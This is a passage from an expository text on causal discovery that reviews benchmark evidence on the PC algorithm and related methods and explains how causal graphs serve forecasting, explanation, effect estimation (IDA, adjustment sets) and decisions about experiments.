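| Measurement error | 19.4 | 12.5 | 19.6 |
| All variables rescaled to variance 1 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 30.7 |

Measurement error and hidden common causes reduced PC's accuracy the most. With measurement error, its graphs were hardly better than empty ones. Exact cancellation, the violation that philosophers have argued about most, added only 1.5 errors, well within the variation between data sets. Values missing at random made almost no difference either, but that was a mild test, because Yi and colleagues dropped the incomplete records and kept the sample size the same.

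Measurement error is so harmful because conditioning on a noisy measurement of a variable removes only part of the dependence that conditioning on its true value would remove. Suppose X → Y → Z is a linear chain in which each arrow has strength 1 and each noise term has variance 1. X and Z are independent given Y. But if we record Y with an error whose variance is half that of Y, X and Z have a partial correlation of 0.32 given the recorded value, and PC keeps a false edge between them. With 2,000 observations the test statistic is about 15, so PC is practically certain to make this mistake. More data would make the mistake even more certain, whereas near-cancellation becomes less of a problem as the sample grows.

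PC also made 12.4 errors when no assumptions were violated. This was despite favorable scoring, since Yi and colleagues counted its undirected edges as pointing the right way and chose the best significance level for each data set, which a researcher who didn't know the true graph could not do. Every causal effect had a strength of at least 0.5, so weak effects don't explain the errors. The graphs are quite dense, with links between almost half of all pairs of variables. Uhler and colleagues and Olko and colleagues both found that near-violations of faithfulness are very common in dense graphs.

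Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, carried out a much larger study of time series, in which a variable can affect others several steps later. They simulated 33 violations at five levels of severity each, and ran ten methods on the data about 30 million times in total. Their measure is the number of errors divided by the number of true arrows, so an empty graph scores 1 and a perfect one 0. For delayed effects, the averages over all the violations were:

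- 0.41 for VarLiNGAM, which adapts LiNGAM to time series
- 0.42 for an ordinary regression of each variable on the past values of all of them
- 0.52 for SVAR-RFCI, a constraint-based method that allows for hidden common causes
- 0.54 for PCMCI+ and 0.60 for PCMCI, two adaptations of PC
- 0.58 for the plain correlation between one variable and another's past values

PCMCI, which tests conditional independence to discard spurious correlations, did slightly worse than correlation alone. These averages depend on the mix of violations, and most of the simulated relationships were linear, which suits regression. The scores also varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of around 0.25.

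The most useful lesson for practice is that a researcher who is unsure how long an effect takes should search too far back for its causes rather than not far enough. All but one of the methods require the user to set how far back to look, and a wrong setting isn't among the 33 mistakes. When Stein and colleagues made these methods stop short of the longest true delay, the methods' scores worsened, rising to between 0.78 and 0.87, and the differences between them mostly disappeared. Looking too far back worsened scores by at most 0.08.

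### How a simulation can give the answer away

In the table from Yi and colleagues, NOTEARS was almost perfect until they rescaled the variables, and then it was barely better than an empty graph. Rescaling changes only the units, and correlations don't depend on units, so PC's results stayed the same.

This happens because variance usually tends to increase along the causal order in simulated data, which is the pattern that methods based on the equal-variance assumption use. Sorting the variables by variance can therefore recover the causal order without any causal reasoning. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald pointed this out in 2021 and used the term *varsortability* for how closely the two orders agree. Varsortability is high in the usual benchmarks, and methods such as NOTEARS exploit it, though their designers didn't intend this. In the study by Yi and colleagues, sorting by variance did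 slightly better than PC before rescaling and worse than random graphs after it.

Kugler and colleagues describe another feature of benchmarks that makes the true graph easier to find. Benchmarks usually draw each possible arrow at random with the same probability. When two variables cause a third in such a graph, they usually have no direct link, so the three form a collider that independences can reveal. These colliders are so common that the equivalence class often contains only a few graphs, and a method that finds the class has nearly found the true graph.

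To show how much this matters, they compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, a program that searches for the equivalence class with the best BIC score. The data had 50 variables, 1,000 observations and non-Gaussian noise, as DirectLiNGAM requires. In theory, DirectLiNGAM can find every arrow and FLOP can find only the class, so they picked a graph at random from FLOP's class for the comparison. On random graphs, FLOP still made fewer errors. They then repeated the test with chains without colliders, changing nothing else. Each chain's class contains 50 graphs, so the arrow directions in FLOP's result depended on the random pick, and DirectLiNGAM made fewer errors.

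They found several more ways to reverse a ranking:

- With more arrows per variable, FLOP quickly became less accurate while DirectLiNGAM held steady. The search wasn't to blame, because in the densest graphs FLOP found wrong graphs whose BIC scores were at least as good as the true graph's.
- With stronger effects along a chain, sorting by variance improved and the other two methods stayed the same.
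- With a different measure of error, the winner changed on the same data. FLOP had fewer wrong arrows, but DirectLiNGAM's graphs were better for choosing which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect.

One recent proposal rescales each variable while generating the data, so that methods can no longer infer the causal order from the variances. Kugler and colleagues found that the rescaling also weakens the effects, which brings the models closer to violating faithfulness and puts FLOP at a slight disadvantage. They conjecture that no benchmark can be neutral, because any choice of graphs, noise and effect sizes favours some methods.

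Kugler and colleagues propose treating these choices as assumptions about the world and stating them openly. If high varsortability makes discovery possible, it is an assumption like faithfulness, and researchers should ask where it holds instead of only removing it from their simulations. The same applies to small equivalence classes. They also want developers to weaken each assumption gradually until their method fails, and to report where that happens. This would make published comparisons much easier to interpret. A geneticist would still not know which simulation resembles her cells, and Kugler and colleagues look to physical test beds such as the causal chambers for that evidence.

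### What the two kinds of test add up to

In both simulations and real data, PC recovers some real structure, but far less than its guarantee would suggest, and much simpler methods often do as well or better. The main problem in both appears to be measurement noise. It spoiled the results for PC in the simulations of Yi and colleagues, and for AVICI and DCDI in those of Sprengel and Velten, and real gene data are very noisy. Hidden common causes appear to be almost as serious a problem. On this evidence, a researcher deciding whether to trust PC should be more concerned about noisy measurements and missing variables than about exact cancellation.

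In simulations, sorting by variance looks like it exploits an artifact, because it stops working when the units change. But it also beat PC on data from real cells, which nobody had designed to be easy. Expression levels of different genes are at least measured in comparable units, so their variances may carry real information about which genes are upstream. That would not help an economist whose variables are in dollars, years and percentages. Theory and clean simulations suggest that data from knock-down experiments should greatly improve a causal graph, but on the real data in CausalBench, the methods designed to use knock-downs gained nothing from them.

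The gene tests are an imperfect measure of constraint-based methods because they reward a graph for listing strong effects, direct or not, while PC is supposed to find direct effects of any strength. Also, neither CausalBench nor the main comparisons by Yi and colleagues include FCI, the algorithm designed for hidden common causes. In TCD-Arena, the one constraint-based method that allows for hidden common causes did better than PCMCI and PCMCI+, but still worse than regression.

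Researchers could test both objections by running PC on data from a causal chamber with every relevant variable recorded, accurate sensors and no feedback. They would increase the sample from hundreds of measurements to millions. If the errors fell towards zero, and PC beat variance sorting even after rescaling, sceptics would have to accept that the assumptions can hold outside a simulation. If the errors levelled off well above zero, defenders could no longer blame hidden causes or noisy instruments. The researchers could then delete one common cause from the records and run FCI, which should omit the arrows that depended on that variable and keep the rest.

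## What the output is worth for explanation, prediction and decision

How much an error in a causal graph matters depends on whether a researcher wants to forecast a variable, explain it, or decide how to change it. Forecasting depends least on the graph being correct, and some of the PC algorithm's worst mistakes about causes don't make forecasts any worse.

### Forecasting when nothing changes

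Suppose X and Y are the only measured variables, each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. PC returns the undirected edge X – Y. Whichever way the arrow points, the best linear forecast of Y is 0.6 times X, and the forecast errors have variance 0.64. All the graphs in a Markov equivalence class can fit the same observational distribution, so a forecaster can use any of them.

The graph is useful because missing edges reduce the number of parameters an analyst has to estimate. An unrestricted distribution of ten two-valued variables has 1,023 free parameters. If the variables form a chain, every graph in the Markov equivalence class has only 19.

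A causally wrong graph may predict as well as the true one. In the earlier exam example, PC wrongly makes the mark a cause of studying, confidence or both. The only independence its graph entails does hold, so with unlimited data its forecasts are as good as the true graph's. Hidden common causes don't harm prediction either. A dead radio is a good sign that the car won't start, because a flat battery can cause both, even though repairing the radio wouldn't start the car.

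Predictions get worse when the graph omits a real dependence. In the example of the two fair coins and the bell, PC returns no links. Someone relying on that graph would give the bell a 50% chance of ringing even after seeing both coins, although the coins determine whether it rings.

### Forecasting after a change

Now suppose the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. If X causes Y, and only the causes of X have changed, the old forecast of 0.6 times X is still the best one and its errors still have variance 0.64.

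But suppose Y is the severity of an infection, X is a blood test that responds to it, and the laboratory has switched to a noisier test. The covariance of X and Y is still 0.6, so the best multiplier falls to 0.6/4, or 0.15. A doctor who keeps using 0.6 makes errors with variance 1.72, compared with 1 if she ignored the test. If the variables are Gaussian, she could not have foreseen this problem from the old data on X and Y, because both graphs fit those data equally well.

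A cause's effects on an outcome can also stop cancelling. In Hesslow's example, the birth control pill directly causes three cases of thrombosis a year per 10,000 women and prevents three by preventing pregnancy. Suppose the women who don't take it switch to another contraceptive that works equally well and has no effect on the blood. The pill would then prevent no extra pregnancies, so its users would have three more cases a year per 10,000 than other women. A forecast based on PC's graph, which has no link between the pill and thrombosis, would miss the difference.

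*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) uses the stability of causal relationships to find causes. Its method needs data from at least two environments, such as normal cells and cells with various genes deleted. For every set of candidate predictors, the method tests whether the outcome Y depends on them in the same way in all environments. It returns only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

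The set of Y's true direct causes should pass, provided that no environment changes how Y responds to them and no hidden variable affects both them and Y. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set passes at least 95% of the time. The method returns only variables that belong to every passing set, so whenever the true set passes, every variable returned is a direct cause. This bounds the error without assuming faithfulness. But the method often returns nothing, for example when the environments don't differ in any way that affects Y, because the empty set then passes.

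In simulations of 100 linear Gaussian settings, invariant prediction kept its rate of false causes within 5%. The rates for all the other methods, including GES and LiNGAM, reached 40% or more in some settings. LiNGAM was the best at finding exactly the right set of causes in 54 settings, and invariant prediction was the best in 23.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* also applies the method to 4,739 American pupils, split by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 predicted degree completion equally well in both groups. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree had effects clearly different from zero. Both are plausible causes, but there was no experiment to check them against.

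### What a graph can explain

James Woodward holds that we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if somebody had intervened on its causes. On this account, a drop in air pressure and a falling barometer both predict a storm, but only the drop in pressure explains it, because moving the barometer's needle by hand would not stop the storm.

A correct arrow from X to Y is part of an explanation of Y, though it doesn't show how large the effect is, and in a PAG the effect may be indirect. The undirected edge X – Y explains neither variable, because it allows both X → Y, where changing X would change Y, and Y → X, where it would not. If a PAG contains X o→ Y, the arrowhead at Y rules out Y as part of the explanation of X.

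A missing edge is informative when faithfulness holds, but when faithfulness fails, the edge may be missing because two real mechanisms cancel out. Woodward's test for a direct cause is to intervene on one variable while holding the others fixed. If we prevented every pregnancy and then varied who took the pill, the rate of thrombosis would change. The pill is therefore a cause of thrombosis, and a doctor whose patient has a clot needs to know that, even if the pill makes no difference to the overall rate. PC's graph omits this mechanism and adds a false one, in which thrombosis causes pregnancy. A graph that leaves a room's temperature unconnected to a heating system run by a thermostat also cannot be used to explain why the room is warm. Both graphs are good enough for forecasting while the mechanisms stay balanced, so violations of faithfulness can do much more harm to explanation than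 to forecasting.

Even with the right graph, we have to be clear about which change we are asking about. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* gives an example in which X2 affects both X1 and X3 with strength 0.8, and

Y = X1 + X3 + noise

A regression of Y on all three variables gives X2 a coefficient of zero, so X2 seems irrelevant. But raising X2 by one unit raises Y by 1.6, more than either of the others does. In a second version,

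Y = −X1 + 2 · X2 − X3 + noise

Here X2 has the largest coefficient but the smallest total effect, 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. Each coefficient describes the effect of changing one variable while holding the other two fixed, which is a different intervention from changing X2 and letting the other variables respond.

Researchers often print all their coefficients in one table, which encourages readers to interpret them all the same way. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) warn in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* that some may be total effects, some direct effects, and some neither.

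### Computing effects from a whole class

A decision usually depends on the size of an effect. Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann, who wrote *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed a way to estimate effects without choosing one graph from the class. Their method, IDA (intervention-calculus when the DAG is absent), has three steps:

1. Use PC to estimate the CPDAG.
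2. For each graph in the class, find the direct causes of X.
3. Regress Y on X and those direct causes, and record the coefficient of X as a possible effect. If Y is itself a direct cause of X, record zero.

If X – Y has a correlation of 0.6, the possible effects of X on Y are 0.6 and 0. If X causes Y, X has no direct causes to adjust for, and regressing Y on X gives 0.6. If Y causes X, changing X has no effect on Y.

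The answer is more useful in the heart disease example. Income, diet and exercise are related as diet – income – exercise, and diet and exercise both affect heart disease. Suppose all four variables have variance 1, diet and exercise each have a correlation of 0.5 with income, and better diet and more exercise each directly reduce heart disease with strength 0.4. PC cannot determine the directions of the two edges that meet at income. If income affects diet, we adjust for income and find an effect of −0.4. If diet affects income, it also reduces heart disease through income and exercise, and the total effect is −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.5. A better diet therefore reduces heart disease by at least 0.4 in every possible graph. The smallest absolute effect across these graphs is a lower bound on the size of the true effect, and IDA uses this bound to rank variables.

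Listing every graph in the class soon becomes impossible. Only the direct causes of X affect the regression, so IDA can instead look at the undirected edges at X and try each set of those neighbours as causes. It skips any set that would create a new collider at X. A chain of 100 variables has 100 graphs in its class, but a variable in the middle has only three possible sets of direct causes: none, the left neighbour, or the right neighbour. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that this shortcut finds exactly the same possible effects as listing every graph.

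It doesn't count how many graphs imply each effect or record which effects the same graph implies. The second omission matters when someone plans to change several variables at once, because a combination of effects is possible only if a single graph implies all of them. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extended the approach to such interventions.

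The lower bound is valid only if the class is right. Suppose diet affects income, income affects exercise, and exercise affects heart disease, all with the same strengths as before, but diet has no direct effect on heart disease. A hidden gene produces the rest of the correlation between diet and disease. The data can be identical to the first version's, so IDA still reports −0.4 and −0.5, but the true effect is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1.

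IDA's list of possible effects can also omit the true effect when faithfulness fails. In the exam example, raising confidence by one unit raises the mark by 0.5. In every graph in the equivalence class that PC returns, studying, mark and confidence are in a line with the mark in the middle. IDA therefore never adjusts for studying when it estimates the effect of confidence on the mark, and it lists only 0.78 and 0.

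### Choosing when the effect is uncertain

Suppose a one-unit increase in Y is worth 1, and raising X by one unit costs c. With X – Y and a correlation of 0.6, the net gains are:

| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X | 0.6 − c | −c |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If c is more than 0.6, doing nothing is better whichever graph is true. If c is zero, raising X is never worse than doing nothing. Between those values, the data don't determine which choice is better.

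Someone who gives X → Y a probability of q expects to gain 0.6q − c by raising X, where c is the cost of doing so. Raising X is then worthwhile if q is above 25% when c is 0.15, and above 67% when c is 0.4. Someone who looks only at the worst case, in which X has no effect on Y, would never raise X at any positive cost. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret compares the loss of c if X has no effect with the missed gain of 0.6 − c if it does, and raises X whenever c is below 0.3.

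The probability q has to come from outside the data. Giving each graph in the class an equal probability is not a reliable way to set q, because the number of graphs that imply an effect depends partly on how many ways the edges elsewhere can be directed. For a chain of 100 variables, equal probabilities would give a 1% chance that the first variable affects the last, but a researcher who knows that the first variable occurred first should put that chance close to 100%.

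In the diet example, if the cost is below 0.4 and the equivalence class is correct, none of this affects the decision, because every graph in the class leads to the same action.

### Testing IDA on yeast

Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, tested IDA on the yeast data that Colombo and Maathuis later used to study PC's dependence on the order of the variables. IDA saw only the 63 normal organisms. Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues then used the 234 single-gene deletions to measure the true effects, and counted a prediction as correct if the effect was among the strongest 10%. Of the top 50 predictions from each method, the number correct was:

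- 33 for IDA
- 10 for Lasso and 8 for Elastic-net, two regression methods that were not designed to find causes
- about 5 for random guessing

In five simulated ten-gene networks, IDA's top ten predictions included 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2 of the strongest effects, while Lasso's included 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2.

The yeast result is impressive for 63 observations of 5,361 genes, but Colombo and Maathuis found that listing the genes in a different order sometimes made the ranking no better than chance.

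*Causal inference using invariant prediction* includes a test on a larger yeast data set, with 160 normal organisms and 1,479 gene deletions. A prediction was correct if deleting one gene pushed the other's expression into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range, which happens for about 9% of pairs. Of IDA's top 8 predictions, 2 were correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Invariant prediction got 6 out of 8, but it also used data from deletions of other genes, which IDA did not. With a looser requirement for model fit, invariant prediction made 21 predictions and got 9 right.

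Eight predictions are too few to show that IDA is useless on these data, but they show that the first success is not enough to rely on. All these tests check whether a method can pick out strong effects, not whether IDA's estimate of an effect's size is accurate enough to compare with a cost.

### Effects that the class settles

Sometimes every graph in a class implies the same effect, and the researcher can then estimate a single number. The usual way is adjustment. A set of variables Z is a valid *adjustment set* for the effect of X on Y if

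P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

where the sum is over all values z. In other words, we compare people with the same Z, then average over the whole population. Perković and colleagues give three conditions for this to work in a CPDAG, or in a PAG without selection bias:

1. Every path that might lead causally from X to Y starts with an arrow out of X, and in a PAG that arrow must be visible, meaning that no hidden variable affects both of the variables it joins.
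2. Z contains nothing that might lie on a causal path from X to Y, and nothing that might be an effect of a variable on such a path (apart from X itself).
3. Z blocks every non-causal path between X and Y on which the graph settles which variables are colliders.

They prove that Z is valid for every graph in the class exactly when it meets all three conditions. If no set meets them, no adjustment works for the whole class.

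The graph X – Y fails the first condition. So does the diet example, because diet – income – exercise → disease might be a causal path and starts with an undirected edge. If we know that diet doesn't affect income, the edge between them becomes income → diet. Adjusting for either income or exercise then gives −0.4, provided there are no hidden common causes. In the PAG for the car, the arrow from breakdowns to lateness is visible and there is no other path between them, so the driver doesn't need to adjust for anything.

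The first condition doesn't guarantee that an adjustment set exists. Sometimes the only variable that could block a non-causal path is an effect of X that influences Y, so the second condition excludes it.

We can also calculate some effects that adjustment alone can't give. Suppose a drug (X) lowers blood pressure (M), which affects the risk of stroke (Y), and a hidden trait affects both who takes the drug and who has a stroke. Adjusting for M doesn't give the effect of X on Y. But if X affects Y only through M, and the trait doesn't affect M directly, we can estimate the effect of X on M, estimate the effect of M on Y while adjusting for X, and combine the two. This is Pearl's front-door method, but it requires knowing the graph. These three variables have no independences, so FCI would return circles at both ends of every edge and leave the effect undetermined.

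Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, solved the general problem of identifying causal effects from a PAG when there is no selection bias. They call an effect identifiable if the same formula computes it from the observational distribution for every causal graph the PAG represents. Their algorithm splits the calculation into parts, keeping together variables that might share hidden causes, and either returns a formula or fails. They prove that it fails only when the effect is not identifiable, so no other algorithm could find a formula from the same PAG.

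In a 2022 sequel with the same main title, Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues proved the corresponding result for effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on the profits of small businesses. Chen and Mooij then allowed for selection bias. For CPDAGs with added background knowledge, *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) gives a complete algorithm for identifying subgroup effects. It also shows how to list the possible values of an effect that is not identifiable, as IDA does.

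These theorems all take the graph as given. If a mistaken test has removed an edge, the algorithm may return a formula where it should have failed, and the formula may be wrong.

### One variable, two kinds of cholesterol

All the calculations so far assume that it makes no difference *how* somebody sets X. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what happens when it does. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers measure only the total. The two kinds are independent of each other:

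| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, the risk is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44, or about 0.61. An insurer can use that number to predict risk. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the risk will be 0.8 with high LDL and low HDL, or 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL. No way of setting both levels gives 0.61. Because people with low total cholesterol have a risk of only 0.4, she might advise everyone with a medium total to lower it. That would halve the risk for patients who lower a high LDL level, but quadruple it for patients who lower a high HDL level.

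Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. A randomised trial of a drug that works by changing HDL would give a different result from a trial of one that works by changing LDL, and neither trial would show that the result depended on the choice of drug.

Ambiguous manipulations also undermine conclusions that FCI would otherwise get right. Suppose high HDL causes disease A, high LDL causes disease B, and the data contain A, B, total cholesterol and heart disease. A and B are independent, but become dependent given total cholesterol. FCI therefore puts arrowheads at total cholesterol, which normally means that total cholesterol causes neither A nor B. Yet raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the risk of A from 20% to 90%. If manipulations may be ambiguous, Spirtes and Scheines change the conclusion here from "no effect" to "can't tell".

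The data can sometimes show whether the ambiguity matters. Among people with medium total cholesterol, the risk of heart disease is 36% for those with the first disease and 77% for those without it, because the first disease is a sign of high HDL. Total cholesterol therefore leaves out information about the two kinds of cholesterol that is relevant to heart disease.

In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Both other diseases are then independent of heart disease given the total, and changing the total has the same effect however somebody does it. Spirtes and Scheines find that the researcher can infer this effect without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous, but needs a modified faithfulness assumption because the ordinary one rules out this kind of independence. They had no general algorithm for such cases and left open whether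 a practical one exists.

### When "can't tell" should lead to an experiment

An experiment is worth considering when the possible effects would lead to different decisions. In the diet example, if the programme's cost is 0.05, there is no need to find out whether the effect is −0.4 or −0.5. Even the −0.1 that remained when a hidden gene was responsible would justify the programme. If the cost is 0.3, both values in IDA's list would still justify it, but the −0.1 would not, so a trial may be worthwhile even though IDA's answer seems clear.

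For X – Y, we can calculate how much an experiment is worth. Suppose both directions are equally likely and raising X costs 0.15. Without an experiment, the best choice is to raise X, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.15. If a perfect experiment first showed us the direction, we would raise X only if X causes Y, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.225. The experiment is therefore worth up to 0.075. If raising X costs 0.3, the experiment is worth twice as much, because without it the expected gain is zero whether or not we raise X.

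The best experiment depends on the question. To find out whether the first variable in a chain of 100 affects the last, we need only change the first and watch the last. To learn the whole graph, we should first change a variable in the middle. Which of its neighbours respond shows whether the root of the chain is to its left, to its right or the variable itself. Repeating this in the middle of the remaining part finds the root, and so directs every edge, in at most six experiments. Sometimes a new measurement can replace the experiment. For example, measuring two independent causes of X that affect Y only through X would reveal the direction of X – Y from observational data, if faithfulness holds.

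If there are too many candidates to test them all, even an unreliable ranking can help. Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues recommend following up IDA's predictions with experiments whenever possible. In their yeast test, a biologist who tested IDA's top 50 predictions would have needed about 1.5 experiments for each strong effect she found, compared with about ten if she had chosen at random. A wrong prediction would only waste an experiment, whereas a doctor who prescribed a treatment on the same evidence could harm a patient.

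For cholesterol, the trial should test a particular drug or diet and record HDL and LDL separately. The result would apply to that treatment, and the separate measurements could show whether the result is likely to apply to other treatments that lower total cholesterol.
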